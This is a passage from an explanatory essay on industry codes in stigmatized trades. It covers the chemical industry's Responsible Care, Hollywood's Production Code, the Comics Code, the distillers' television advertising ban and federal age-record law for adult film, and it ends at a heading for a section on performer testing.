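# Industry codes in stigmatized consumer markets, and whether self-regulation held

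## Why disapproved trades write codes, and what it means for a code to hold

An industry code is a written set of rules of conduct that firms in a trade adopt together and that no law requires. American brewers, for example, have one for their advertising. Codes are common in trades that many people disapprove of. Film studios, comic book publishers, distillers, pornographers and video game makers have all written them, often after a scandal and under threat of legislation. Makers of companion chatbots, AI systems that people use for a continuing friendly, romantic or sexual relationship, now face similar pressure.

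A code is one part of self-regulation, in which the trade writes the rules, checks whether members follow them and enforces them when they don't. In a football league, for example, the clubs agree on the rules, and the league appoints the referees and fines clubs that break them. Under co-regulation, the industry drafts a code and a public regulator approves and enforces it. Australia's commercial television stations draft a code of practice, and the national media regulator registers it and can act against stations that break it.

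A stigmatized market is a lawful trade that many people disapprove of, so those who deal with it risk disapproval too. For example, a landlord may turn away a licensed sex shop because the neighbors might object. A gatekeeper is a firm outside the trade that can keep a product from customers by refusing to handle it, such as a supermarket chain that won't stock a certain magazine. Gatekeepers sometimes matter more than the trade's own enforcers. The American game ratings board got much of its force from shops, and card networks now write rules for sexual content online.

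### The reputation commons

In December 1984 toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Other chemical companies suffered too, though they had no part in it. Insurers grew wary of all chemical operations, even those that posed no danger to the public, and one broker said Bhopal had given underwriters "an excuse to say no." Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, according to polls cited in King and Lenox (2000), *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies.

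Scholars call this shared standing a reputation commons because one firm's misconduct damages it for every firm in the trade, much as one herder can ruin a common pasture. Yue and Ingram, in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, give several reasons why outsiders lump firms together. Rivals use similar technology and management, so a failure at one is some evidence about the others. Outsiders rarely know enough to tell good firms from bad ones, and they remember vivid disasters. Behaving well gives a firm little protection, and activists may even prefer to target the better firms because those are the most likely to give in.

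The chemical companies responded with Responsible Care, a code that their main American trade association adopted in October 1989 and made a condition of membership. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, tested whether it repaired the commons. They collected 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000 that each injured or killed someone, and followed the shares of 735 firms with chemical operations. They used the previous year's trading to estimate how each share normally moved with the market. When another firm had an accident, they counted any loss over the next five days beyond what the market's movement predicted as spillover.

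Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the share prices of other firms in the same line of chemicals by about 0.3 percent. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the industry's code, the drop was about 1.1 percent. Over the whole period, an average accident lowered the share price of the firm that had it by 1.4 percent, which is not much more. Once Responsible Care began, the effect on other firms was negligible.

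Fading fear of chemicals does not seem to explain the improvement. When Barnett and King added the time since Bhopal to their models, it explained nothing further. The stronger evidence is that the improvement came from accidents at firms that belonged to the program, whereas a general decline in fear should have softened the reaction to every accident.

They also found that members enjoyed no more protection than non-members. When a member had an accident, the whole trade suffered less, including companies that had never signed up. Those companies could free ride, benefiting from the code without bearing its cost. Suppose a trade has fifty equal firms, and each can spend $1 million on better conduct that saves the whole trade $10 million in lost sales and new regulation. If all fifty pay, each spends $1 million and gains $10 million. But a firm's own spending brings it only a fiftieth of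 the $10 million, or $200,000, so it does better to let the other forty-nine pay.

A large firm with a fifth of that trade, by contrast, would recover $2 million on the same outlay and would pay even if nobody else did. King and Lenox found roughly this pattern in Responsible Care, where firms were more likely to join if they were larger, did little besides chemicals, or had well-known names. They also found that companies were more likely to be members if they polluted more than others of their size and line of business. A dirty firm gains more than most from being associated with a respectable code, and it can free ride by signing and then doing little.

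### What Responsible Care changed

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program, had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, but the codes set no pollution limits. Each company chose its own targets and graded its own progress in an annual report signed by its chief executive. A board member of the industry's trade association described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." Antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another, and the association expelled nobody for falling short in the program's first decade.

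King and Lenox checked the results against federal records of toxic emissions at 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. In the simpler of their two analyses, members improved on this measure more slowly than non-members. In the stricter one, which compared each firm or plant only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The stricter analysis relies on firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. So there is only weak evidence that joining slowed firms' improvement and no evidence that it sped it up.

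Another problem is that firms choose whether to join. If the companies with the hardest pollution problems sign up, members will look slow to cut pollution even if the code helps them. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed this with data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. They needed a factor that would make a company more likely to join without directly affecting pollution at the plant in question. For companies with several plants, they used the circumstances of the other plants. If regulators forced Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, membership would cost Dow less because it would have to do the work anyway, but nothing would have directly changed at its plant in Louisiana.

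Their main estimate was that members' plants emitted about 5 percent more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee than comparable plants outside the program, with a margin of error from 2 percent less to 12 percent more, which includes zero. The better-known estimate of 7 to 9 percent more comes from versions that split the years into blocks, and it is significant only at the 10 percent level. With a larger set of plants and revised methods, they later estimated an average increase of 15.9 percent. For comparison, pollution per employee across all the plants in the first study was falling by about 6 percent a year.

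When the same two researchers looked at safety, however, they found evidence that the code was more than public relations. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a cut of 69 percent. Member plants had more accidents than non-member plants in the raw data, so the result depends entirely on the adjustment for who joins. A different method of adjusting also showed a reduction, but of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

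The slides *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* explain the difference between accidents and pollution by who pays. An accident costs the company itself, through liability and insurance, and managers can do a good deal to prevent accidents by paying attention. Cutting pollution takes capital investment, and much of the benefit goes to people downwind. Chief executives who had to report their safety record to their peers therefore had a reason to improve it that they lacked for emissions.

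The chemical trade repaired its standing with investors and probably became safer, but the code's members did no better than outsiders on pollution, which the code also promised to reduce. Barnett and King suspect that openness accounted for much of this repair, though they did not measure the outreach directly. Companies ran thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising. One city manager who toured an Exxon plant said afterward, "I don't harbor the fears that I had." Such outreach doesn't require a plant to emit less, so a code can improve a trade's reputation without improving its conduct when outsiders cannot see the conduct or don't ask about it.

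Outside inspection is the usual remedy, and the association made third-party certification compulsory from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no discernible effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. A likely reason is that the codes mostly prescribe procedures, so an auditor can certify a plant that has its paperwork in order even if its emissions haven't changed. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members nonetheless received fewer planned visits from federal safety inspectors, and possibly more lenient ones.

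Codes with real penalties have done better. Yue and Ingram describe the New York Clearing House Association, whose member banks shared a reputation because a run on one could start a run on another. The association inspected its members and could punish or exclude them. The banks had worked together before, cheating was hard to hide in their close community, and their daily transactions showed what each contributed and received. For American nuclear operators after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, a regulator could also act on the findings of their own institute. According to King and Lenox, the institute twice passed its private assessments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

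### Forestalling the law

Apart from avoiding penalties, firms may restrain themselves to prevent a law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modeled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. Citizens who want stricter rules must spend money and effort organizing, so they will campaign only if a law would improve enough on what firms already do to justify it. Firms can therefore clean up just enough to make a campaign not worthwhile. Both sides may benefit, because they avoid a political fight. The three economists supported this with evidence that firms cut toxic emissions more where membership in conservation groups, which they used as a proxy for the threat of regulation, had grown.

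The theory has two implications for any code. The code will normally be weaker than the law it replaces, since firms have no reason to go beyond the point where opponents give up. It should also restrain firms less as the threat of a law recedes, so a code written during a Senate hearing is a poor guide to what the same firms will do five years later, when senators have turned to other issues.

Free riding is a smaller obstacle here than the arithmetic above suggests. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite theoretical work by Dawson and Segerson, in which a critical number of firms sustain a code even while others shirk, because those firms would lose the most if the code collapsed and legislation replaced it.

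### When the product is the scandal

A chemical company can live down the stigma of an event like Bhopal. *Against All Odds* (Hudson, 2008) distinguishes this kind of stigma from core stigma, which attaches to what an organization does and whom it serves. No code will make a trade with core stigma respectable, because a pornographer who follows every rule still sells pornography. Such a trade can realistically use a code only to keep landlords, banks, shops and advertisers willing to deal with it, and to keep legislators from banning it.

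Stigma gives firms a strong motive to behave, since they have little goodwill to draw on when something goes wrong. But it also drives away business partners, and once they have gone, a firm has less to lose by breaking the rules. Hudson and Gerardo Okhuysen, in *Not with a Ten-Foot Pole* (2009), studied men's bathhouses and found them working to shield customers and suppliers from disapproval by association. Yue and Ingram cite research on American brewers showing that disapproval can also move a trade elsewhere. When one state passed a prohibition law, breweries multiplied in neighboring states, and the number of local breweries fell only after many nearby states had passed such laws.

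Legislators also have reason to avoid co-regulation, because it needs a public official to approve a text that sets out what acceptable pornography or gambling looks like. A politician who votes for that gives opponents an easy line of attack, so denouncing or ignoring the trade is safer. This is an argument from incentives rather than a measured effect, but if it is right, it weakens the bargain in the Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett model. Firms in that model restrain themselves so that legislators will leave them alone, but legislators who gain votes by attacking a trade however it behaves have no reason to leave it alone. Enforcement then tends to fall to gatekeepers, who can refuse a product without approving of anything.

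### Four tests of a code

Whether a code has held involves four questions, and a code can pass on some and fail on others. One is coverage, or how much of the market the code binds. Coverage depends on what is counted, so Responsible Care's members were only about 130 of some 1,500 chemical firms in 1990 but owned roughly a third of the plants. Coverage matters most where customers can easily switch, because a strict rule for some suppliers may only cause displacement, the movement of customers to suppliers that don't follow it.

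Compliance is what outside checks find, rather than what members report about themselves. The standard check on sales to minors is mystery shopping, in which testers, often minors themselves, pose as customers and try to buy. Durability is how long the rules last under commercial pressure. It takes years to judge, and it remains untested until someone has a financial reason to break the code.

Effect, meaning whether the harm falls, is the hardest of the four to judge, because harm can fall for other reasons. Toxicity-weighted emissions from the American chemical industry dropped by nearly half over the years that King and Lenox studied. The association could have claimed credit for that drop, but non-members improved faster after 1990, while members kept improving at about the same rate as before the code existed.

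## Films, comic books and liquor on the air, 1930 to 1996

American film studios, comic book publishers and distillers all adopted codes between 1930 and 1954, and each code lasted more than thirty years. The film and comic book codes depended on companies that controlled access to customers, and they lost their force once producers found another way to reach those customers. The distillers relied much more on one another's restraint, and their code collapsed within months after a large member broke it.

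### Hollywood's seal of approval

In 1915 the Supreme Court ruled that states could censor films before the public saw them. By the 1920s seven states and many cities had censorship boards, and more than 60 percent of the studios' domestic sales came from those places. The leading film companies formed a trade association in 1922 and hired Will Hays, a former postmaster general, to hold off further censorship. In 1930 Hays presented the Production Code, which Daniel Lord, a Jesuit priest, had written. It banned any film that would lower the moral standards of its audience and required that sin and crime be punished in every plot.

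Studios at first obeyed the Code unevenly. Koppes, in *Show Stoppers* (2012), explains this as the usual problem of a cartel: the studio that made a daring film kept the ticket sales, while the whole industry shared the blame for the outrage. Weekly attendance fell from about 80 million in 1930 to 55 million in 1933, and most of the big studios were losing money. A studio that disagreed with the Code's reviewers could appeal to a jury of other producers, who usually sided with the studio because each of them might need the same favor later.

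Pressure from the Catholic Church changed this. Its bishops launched the Legion of Decency, whose members pledged to stay away from indecent films, and in 1934 the cardinal of Philadelphia told Catholics there to boycott the movies. Reports at the time put the drop in receipts at 40 percent, while Koppes puts it at 15 to 20 percent in neighborhood theaters. According to Maltby, in *The Production Code and the Hays Office*, Joseph Breen, who worked for Hays, helped plan the campaign and proposed threatening boycotts in cities where a major studio owned many theaters. Warner Bros., the last studio to resist Breen, owned many theaters in Philadelphia.

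On June 13, 1934, the association's board agreed to stricter rules. Breen would run a new office, the Production Code Administration, which would review scripts and finished films and issue a seal to the films it approved. Member companies promised not to release a film without a seal. The board abolished the producers' jury and heard appeals itself in New York, where executives had less sympathy for filmmakers. In July it added a fine of $25,000 for breaking the rules.

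The association never tried to collect the fine, and Maltby thinks any attempt would probably have broken antitrust law. The studios' ownership of theaters mattered more. In 1945 the five largest studios had interests in 17 percent of American theaters, but those theaters paid 45 percent of the film rental that the eight leading distributors received, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Paramount Pictures, Inc.* (1948). In cities of more than 100,000 people, the five studios had interests in at least 70 percent of the first-run theaters, which showed new films before anyone else. A federal study, *Investigation of concentration of economic power* (1940), concluded that an independent producer's major film would fail financially without a seal because the studios' theaters could not show it.

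Breen's office also saved its members money. Once films had sound, a censor who cut a line could make a scene unintelligible, so studios preferred to learn of likely objections before filming. Breen's staff usually commented on a script within 72 hours.

One court case casts doubt on how strong the barrier to unsealed films was. Howard Hughes's company sued the association in a dispute over advertisements for *The Outlaw* and claimed that more than 90 percent of theaters refused unsealed films. In *Hughes Tool Co. v. Motion Picture Ass'n of America, Inc.*, Judge Bright (1946) wrote that the company had not shown a single such refusal and that many unsealed films were playing around the country. He was ruling on a preliminary motion with limited evidence. His account is consistent with a barrier that mattered most for expensive films, which needed the first-run theaters to earn back their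 cost.

### How the seal lost its force

The Justice Department sued the eight leading film companies in 1938. On May 3, 1948, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the finding that they had broken antitrust law and sent the case back to a lower court for a remedy. The five studios that owned theaters then settled one by one, from RKO in November 1948 to Loew's, the parent of MGM, in February 1952. The settlements required the studios to sell their theaters to new, independent companies, as Torres (2020) recounted when she ended the settlements in *United States v. Paramount Pictures, Inc.* The Code remained lawful, but the companies that had signed it no longer owned the best theaters.

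In 1952 the Supreme Court also ruled that the First Amendment protects films. The ruling weakened the censors, whose cuts the studios had used the Code to avoid. A year later the director Otto Preminger made *The Moon Is Blue*, a comedy that included the words "virgin" and "mistress." Breen's office refused it a seal, and United Artists, which had never owned theaters, released it anyway. According to TCM's *The Moon Is Blue*, no major Hollywood company had previously defied the Code in this way. By January 1954 the film had played in almost 3,500 theaters in the United States and Canada, and United Artists expected about $4 million from domestic distribution, according to *Modernization of Production Code Advocated by Goldwyn* (1954), an article for theater owners in Harrison's Reports. In the same issue the producer Samuel Goldwyn, who supported the Code, warned that others would bypass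 it unless the association modernized it.

Television added a motive for taking such risks, since weekly attendance had halved by the mid-1950s. The association replaced the Code with age ratings in 1968. It could have done something similar in the 1930s, when British theaters already restricted some films to adults. But the studios had borrowed heavily to build large theaters and needed audiences of all ages to fill them, and the Code itself stated that exhibitors built theaters "for the masses." A single standard for all ages suited that business and limited adults to what the association thought fit for children.

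### What the studios left out

The restrictions went beyond sex and swearing. In 1936 MGM spent $200,000 on the rights to *It Can't Happen Here*, Sinclair Lewis's novel about a dictatorship in the United States, and then dropped the film. Breen suggested replacing the word "capitalist" with "lunatic" in the film *Winterset*. He saw nothing sinister in rejecting scripts that made a senator the villain or showed dishonest police.

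Much of this had no basis in the Code. Maltby attributes it to a broader "industry policy" of not offending anyone powerful at home or abroad, and thinks MGM dropped the Lewis film for business reasons. But Breen's letters often mixed Code rulings with political advice, so a studio could not easily tell which was which. The antitrust suit forced a change here too, a decade before the studios lost their theaters. An internal review in 1938 urged Breen's office to separate its rulings from its advice and to judge political films by whether they were fair, not whether they were "desirable." The association's officials later voiced their doubts about *Confessions of a Nazi Spy* far more cautiously.

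Koppes notes that southern theaters had particular influence over how films portrayed race, because studios did not want to lose any ticket sales. Independent producers were vulnerable because their larger competitors ran the body that judged their films. The 1940 federal study found few complaints from independents but questioned whether any trade should have such power over its rivals.

### Comic books and their wholesalers

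Comic books went through the same sequence faster. In spring 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham published *Seduction of the Innocent*, which blamed comics for juvenile delinquency, and a Senate subcommittee held hearings in New York on April 21 and 22 and June 4. William Gaines, whose company EC published horror comics, told the senators that a cover showing a severed head and a bloody ax was in good taste for a horror comic. Other publishers wanted to end the controversy quickly, and in October they formed a trade association and adopted the Comics Code. The historian Amy Kiste Nyberg describes its 41 provisions as purging sex and violence, requiring respect for parents and government, and discouraging slang.

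Publishers sent each issue to the association's reviewers before printing and put a seal on the cover if it passed. The seal mattered because the wholesalers who supplied newsstands agreed to carry only approved comics, with exceptions for Dell and *Classics Illustrated*. Gaines refused to join at first but gave in when he found he could not distribute his comics without the seal.

Gaines resigned on October 25, 1955, after a dispute over a science fiction story. By his own account, the reviewers objected to showing sweat on the face of a Black astronaut, citing a rule against ridiculing any race. His business manager remembered them objecting to robots that could think. Gaines closed his comic book line and turned to *Mad*, which the Code did not cover because it was a magazine. Several other publishers closed in the same decade, partly because of the Code, though Nyberg also blames distribution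 troubles and competition from television. In her view, the Code did lasting damage to the medium by requiring every approved comic to suit the youngest readers, which reinforced the belief that comics were only for children.

The comics code survived a breach by a large publisher while the wholesalers remained in place. In 1971 Marvel published *Spider-Man* issues about drug abuse after the association refused permission. The association called a special meeting to rebuke Marvel, which promised not to publish without the seal again. The publishers had meanwhile relaxed the rules on crime and lifted the ban on horror, and they later added guidance on drug stories.

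The Code began to decline as specialist comic shops spread in the late 1970s and the 1980s, because the distributors that supplied them directly did not require a seal. Charles Brownstein, former director of the Comic Book Legal Defense Fund, a group that defends comics publishers in court, said "the Comics Code was all about the distribution." According to the fund, when the reviewers rejected an issue of *Swamp Thing*, its publisher, DC, removed the whole series from the Code and sold it only through these shops. Other members of the association set up separate lines for the same shops.

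The 1989 rewrite of the Comics Code gave DC the looser principles it wanted, but newsstand sales kept shrinking. Marvel left in 2001 to use its own ratings, and DC and Archie dropped the seal in 2011. The Comic Book Legal Defense Fund acquired the rights to the seal that September. Gravett, in *Seal of Approval*, compares Superman covers from 1955 and 2011, where the stamp goes from prominent to tiny.

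### Liquor on the air

American distillers gave up radio advertising in 1936 to placate people angered by the end of Prohibition, and extended the promise to television in 1948. Brewers and winemakers, whose products aroused less hostility, made no such promise. The networks also kept to the arrangement, but distillers could still approach local stations that needed the money.

The promise became expensive as people drank less liquor. Hemphill reported in *Regulation* (1998), a magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, that sales fell from about 200 million cases in 1979 to 135 million in 1996, while beer's share of the alcohol market grew. The lack of advertising explains only part of this. Drunk-driving laws and health concerns also hurt sales. Most of the lost volume was whiskey, while vodka, rum and tequila gained market share under the same restriction.

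In the fall of 1995 Seagram executives wrote a 27-page memorandum on returning to the air. They chose to begin quietly on cable and local stations rather than announce that they were leaving the agreement. A whiskey commercial ran during a horse show on cable in March 1996 and on a station in Corpus Christi, Texas, in June. Seagram argued that the restriction penalized spirits while beer and wine advertised freely, as the Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1996) reported. Competitors soon began planning their own broadcast advertising. On November 7 the trade association's policy board, whose eight members sold about 90 percent of the country's spirits, voted unanimously to end the ban.

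President Clinton urged the distillers to "get back on the ban," and the Republican Senate majority leader, Trent Lott, called the decision a big mistake. Representative Joseph Kennedy had already proposed a law to make the ban mandatory, but in May 1996 the Supreme Court had struck down Rhode Island's restrictions on advertising liquor prices, which made such a law hard to defend. The Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation, though its consumer protection director said it would be hard to treat liquor differently from beer. The Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, split two to two in July 1997 on whether to hold its own inquiry, so the proposal failed.

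The broadcasters did more than the government to keep liquor commercials off the air. ABC, CBS and Fox said they would refuse them, and NBC advised its stations to do the same. ESPN, MTV and Turner also refused. They had money at stake, because brewers had spent $626 million on television advertising in 1995 and a fight over whiskey could have led to restrictions on beer. In April 1998 the big networks were still refusing, but Seagram was getting around them by buying time on independent stations in smaller markets, the Los Angeles Times reported.

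Brewers wanted to keep beer separate from liquor. In December 1996 they objected to an advertising industry body's plan to review complaints about alcohol and cigarette advertisements that might influence minors, and the body dropped the plan. The distillers proposed a common code for beer, wine and spirits in April 1997, but the brewers' and winemakers' associations did not support it.

### The four tests

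Hollywood's code had the widest coverage, because nonmembers could submit films on the same terms as the big studios and had good reason to. The Comics Code reached almost every newsstand title, with two exceptions that wholesalers allowed. The distillers' rule bound nearly all spirits but left out beer and wine, which made up about 70 percent of the alcohol market by 1995, so children could still see a great deal of alcohol advertising on television during the ban.

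Only the film code faced regular outside checks, from state and city censors, who did not always trust its seal. After Hughes cut *The Outlaw* to win approval, censors in five states and two cities demanded further cuts. Comics reviewers worked for the publishers, and nobody outside the industry routinely checked their decisions. The distillers' promise needed no inspectors because anyone with a television could see a breach, but there was no penalty for breaking it.

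The film code worked poorly for four years, held firmly for about nineteen and lingered for another fifteen. The Comics Code was effective for about 25 years, and its stamp stayed in use for three more decades as its influence declined. The television ban on spirits advertising lasted 48 years and ended eight months after Seagram's first commercial.

The record is weakest on the codes' effects. The film code clearly changed films, but there is no good evidence that it improved the morals of the children who watched them. The Payne Fund paid for the main research behind the campaign, which reached cautious conclusions that a popular book then sensationalized. Wertham's case against comics rested on his psychiatric practice and offered no way to measure whether the comics code reduced delinquency. Hays's association can also take little credit for stopping new censorship laws, since no major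 state passed one after Massachusetts voters rejected censorship in a 1922 referendum, eight years before the film code existed.

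## Adult film: age records required by law and testing run by the trade, 1986 to 2021

American producers of adult films say that refusing to film minors was already the rule in their trade in the 1980s. Jeffrey Douglas, chair of the Free Speech Coalition, the trade association for adult businesses, testified that producers everywhere had performers sign a release with some statement of age before federal law required anything. He added that no sane producer would knowingly use a minor. Judge Michael Baylson of the federal District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania summarized the testimony in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Holder* (2013).

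In 1988 Congress required producers to check each performer's identification and keep records showing that performers were adults. This requirement, Section 2257 of the federal criminal code, is a law rather than an industry code, and violators can go to prison. But when the FBI inspected the records, it was checking a standard that the trade already claimed to meet. The trade also had performers tested regularly for infections, which Section 2257 did not cover.

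### From a signed statement to a file

Congress banned commercial child pornography in 1978 and extended the ban to noncommercial material in 1984. In 1986 a federal commission on pornography reported that these laws had pushed child pornography out of public view but had not ended the trade. The commission also found that producers of legal pornography generally sought out young-looking performers. The Third Circuit's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Attorney General United States of America* (2020) recounts that police who watched a film often couldn't tell a child from a young adult, which made investigation nearly impossible.

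The 1988 law made producers, rather than the police, responsible for establishing performers' ages. The Justice Department issued its first detailed rules in April 1992, according to the Federal Register (2005). Lawsuits then delayed the law for years, and the record-keeping rules ultimately covered only scenes filmed after July 3, 1995.

Before filming a scene, a company must examine each performer's photo ID and record their legal name, date of birth and every other name they have used, including stage names. The company keeps a legible copy of each ID and a copy of the scene, with its web address if the scene goes online. It files these records under the performer's legal name and indexes them by every alias and title, so an inspector who knows only a stage name from one film can find that performer's ID and the company's other films with them.

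The company must keep these files apart from its other records and make them available at least 20 hours a week. It must also state on every copy of the scene where it keeps the records. On a website, a link to that statement is enough, according to EFF's *2257 Reporting Requirements*. A specialist firm can hold the files, but Douglas testified that the producer remains criminally liable for that firm's mistakes. A first offense carries up to five years in prison, and a later one carries two to ten.

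A company that puts another producer's scene in a compilation, or posts it on a website whose sexual content it manages, becomes a "secondary producer" and must keep age records too. It can accept copies from the original producer but must keep that producer's name and address. Photo laboratories, telecommunications companies and businesses that only distribute the finished product are exempt. In 2006 Congress extended the law to simulated sex but exempted some producers, mainly in mainstream film and television, because it thought other rules already kept minors out of such scenes.

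The age-record rules burdened some producers more than others. The Sinclair Institute, which makes sex-education films, spent about $75,000 a year on compliance and held drills in producing records for an inspector. Two sex educators ran an online gallery of anonymous photographs of genitals, meant to reassure people about their own bodies. They lacked the paperwork for most of its more than 2,000 images and took down all but 200 to 300. New submissions almost stopped once contributors had to identify themselves.

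### Twenty-nine inspections

The law had no inspectors for its first 18 years. *How Judge Baylson Came To His Conclusion To Strike 2257* (Kernes, 2018) reports that Attorney General John Ashcroft admitted to Congress that the government had never enforced the law. In spring 2006 his successor, Alberto Gonzales, asked the FBI to start inspections. The bureau had never done regulatory inspections, and it gave the job to Chuck Joyner, a supervisor in Los Angeles, and a handful of retired agents on contract.

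Joyner's team built a list of producers that grew from about 300 to 1,200, and picked companies from it at random. Before each visit, a contractor bought some of the company's films and captured an image of each performer's face. The FBI's *2257 Program* describes how inspectors then arrived without notice, asked for those performers' records and compared the faces with the IDs on file. The inspectors wore business clothes. Chip Burrus, an FBI official, said that producers had braced for an armed raid and instead met "suits and pencils," according to Government Executive's *FBI official* (2006).

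Burrus also said, after two inspections, that producers had been compliant so far. But *Inside the FBI Inspections of Adult Movie Company Age-Verification Records* (Calvert and Richards, 2008) reports that by August 2007 the team had made 24 inspections and found only four companies in full compliance. Another 17 fixed their files within the week that Joyner allowed, and three could not. The FBI made 29 inspections in all between July 2006 and September 2007, and found at least one violation at 86 percent of the producers.

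That figure makes the trade look worse than it was. Only one producer had no records at all, and Baylson found that many of the violations were superficial, such as a label that stayed on screen too briefly. But Joyner told Calvert and Richards that several companies lacked IDs for entire films, and that some photocopies were so dark that the face was "just an ink blot." He called the industry's record keeping overall "very poor." Companies improved once they knew that someone might look. Before that, he thought, owners could tell themselves that nobody was checking.

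The inspectors found no underage performers, but in two cases the ID on file made the performer 16 or 17 at the time of filming. In one case, the company had filed the wrong card. In the other, the performer was an adult who had lost her own ID and borrowed her roommate's. The borrowed card showed a 16-year-old, but it used a foreign calendar and nobody at the company had converted the date. A signed release would never have exposed this, and the company's own ID check had missed it.

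The clean result is weak evidence about the rest of the trade. Joyner thought that minors were more likely to be found at internet companies than at established producers, and the program had barely reached the internet. The program also skipped republishers, still photographers and people who uploaded their own videos.

The first charges under the law came from outside the inspection program. In September 2006 the company behind *Girls Gone Wild*, a video series in which young women undressed for the camera, pleaded guilty to failing to keep records and label its films. The company, an affiliate and their founder, Joe Francis, agreed to pay $2.1 million, according to the Department of Justice's *‘Girls Gone Wild’ Pleads Guilty In Sexual Exploitation Case* (2006). Francis said footage of minors had appeared in at least two DVDs because of the missing records, according to the Los Angeles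 Times' *Maker of ‘Girls Gone Wild’ Runs Afoul of Law on Minors*. As of June 2007 no inspection had led to charges, though prosecutors were reviewing several reports.

Joyner expected to continue at about one inspection every two weeks through 2008. But a federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held the law unconstitutional in the fall of 2007, and headquarters told the team to stop. The Justice Department closed the program in early 2008.

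Some producers told Joyner that the paperwork was less trouble than their taxes, while others called it government harassment. At trade conferences, Joyner heard lawyers urge companies to expose any firm that broke the law, because its conduct would hurt them all. Chemical makers had likewise reasoned after Bhopal that one company's accident would hurt the whole industry.

### Four trips to the appeals court

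The Free Speech Coalition sued in Pennsylvania in 2009 with a photographers' association and ten other plaintiffs: four photographers, five producers of sex education and one journalist. The coalition had asked many adult companies to join, but most refused because they didn't want attention or didn't want to be seen fighting a law against child pornography, according to its *Long-Running 2257 Legal Battle Over as FSC Declares Victory* (2021). The trade's main legal challenge therefore had few ordinary pornographers among its named plaintiffs, which later limited what it won.

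The case reached the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, four times. In 2012 the judges revived the suit after Baylson had dismissed it. They also ruled that the law was neutral toward the content of speech, because Congress had aimed at child abuse, not at any message. A neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny, which doesn't require the government to choose the least restrictive method. After a trial in 2013, Baylson upheld nearly all of the law, objecting only to surprise inspections in producers' homes.

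On the second appeal, the Third Circuit (2015) agreed with Baylson about the records but disagreed about the inspections, holding them unconstitutional as applied to the plaintiffs. Officials can inspect some closely regulated trades, such as gun dealing, without a warrant. The judges ruled that pornography wasn't one of them. They also ruled that the inspections didn't need to be a surprise. FBI agents had testified that nobody could easily fake a full set of cross-indexed records within a day.

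A month later, the U.S. Supreme Court held in a case about a town's sign rules that a law that singles out speech by its subject must pass strict scrutiny, however good its purpose. It also struck down a Los Angeles rule that let police examine hotels' guest registers on demand. The Third Circuit (2016) reheard the challenge to the age-records law and followed both decisions. It struck down the warrantless inspections for all producers and told Baylson to reconsider the record-keeping duties under strict scrutiny.

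In 2018 Baylson held most of those duties unconstitutional and barred the government from enforcing them against anyone. Both sides appealed, with the plaintiffs seeking broader relief.

Strict scrutiny allows a restriction on speech only if no less restrictive method would serve the same compelling purpose. Everyone agreed that protecting children was compelling, so the main issue in the 2020 appeal was whether the law needed to cover performers who were clearly adults. The government conceded that people might confuse a child with an adult of up to about 30, but not with someone clearly older. Its medical expert had testified that the vast majority of people aged 30 or older could not pass for minors. Among the plaintiffs for whom the court had exact figures, between 40 and 76 percent of performers were at least 30. Checking those performers' identification did not protect children, and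 Congress could have exempted them. The Third Circuit therefore held that the requirements for age checks, records and labels violated the ten plaintiffs' rights.

Stephen Lawrence, the other FBI supervisor in the inspection program, had argued at trial for a rule without exceptions. If producers needed records only for performers under 25, he said, a producer with no paperwork could claim that the performer was older, and inspectors often couldn't disprove it. The court's reasoning partly answers this objection, because it concerned only performers aged 30 or older who are clearly visible in the picture. But it doesn't help an inspector who thinks a visible performer is 24 when the producer says she is 31.

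The judges refused to strike down the law for everyone because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that its invalid uses were substantial compared with its valid ones. The government's expert had found that about a third of the pages on the three most popular pornography sites carried words related to young adults, so the law had a great many valid uses. The court also held that the coalition couldn't claim relief for its members, since the law's effect on each had to be judged separately, and it told Judge Baylson to limit his order to the ten plaintiffs.

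In March 2021, Elizabeth Prelogar, the acting solicitor general, told Congress that the government would not ask the Supreme Court to review the ruling. Her letter (Department of Justice, 2021) called the decision "largely favorable to the government" and noted that the law still applied in full to the commercial pornography industry. The Free Speech Coalition also declared victory, saying that agents could no longer arrive without a warrant and that prosecutors would now struggle to win a case.

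Every commercial producer must still keep age records, even one that films only 60-year-olds, but the government has no routine way to see them. The Department of Justice (2016) said that it could inspect with administrative warrants, which courts can grant for routine checks, and that it was drafting new rules, but it had run no inspection program since 2008.

The coalition opposes the complicated filing rules and the criminal penalties but not age checks, and it still advises members to keep records. It warns that poor records could expose a producer to a child pornography prosecution, and adds that anyone who buys or licenses a film library will want the paperwork. Card networks have since made similar identity checks a condition of accepting payments.

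### Testing performers for infections

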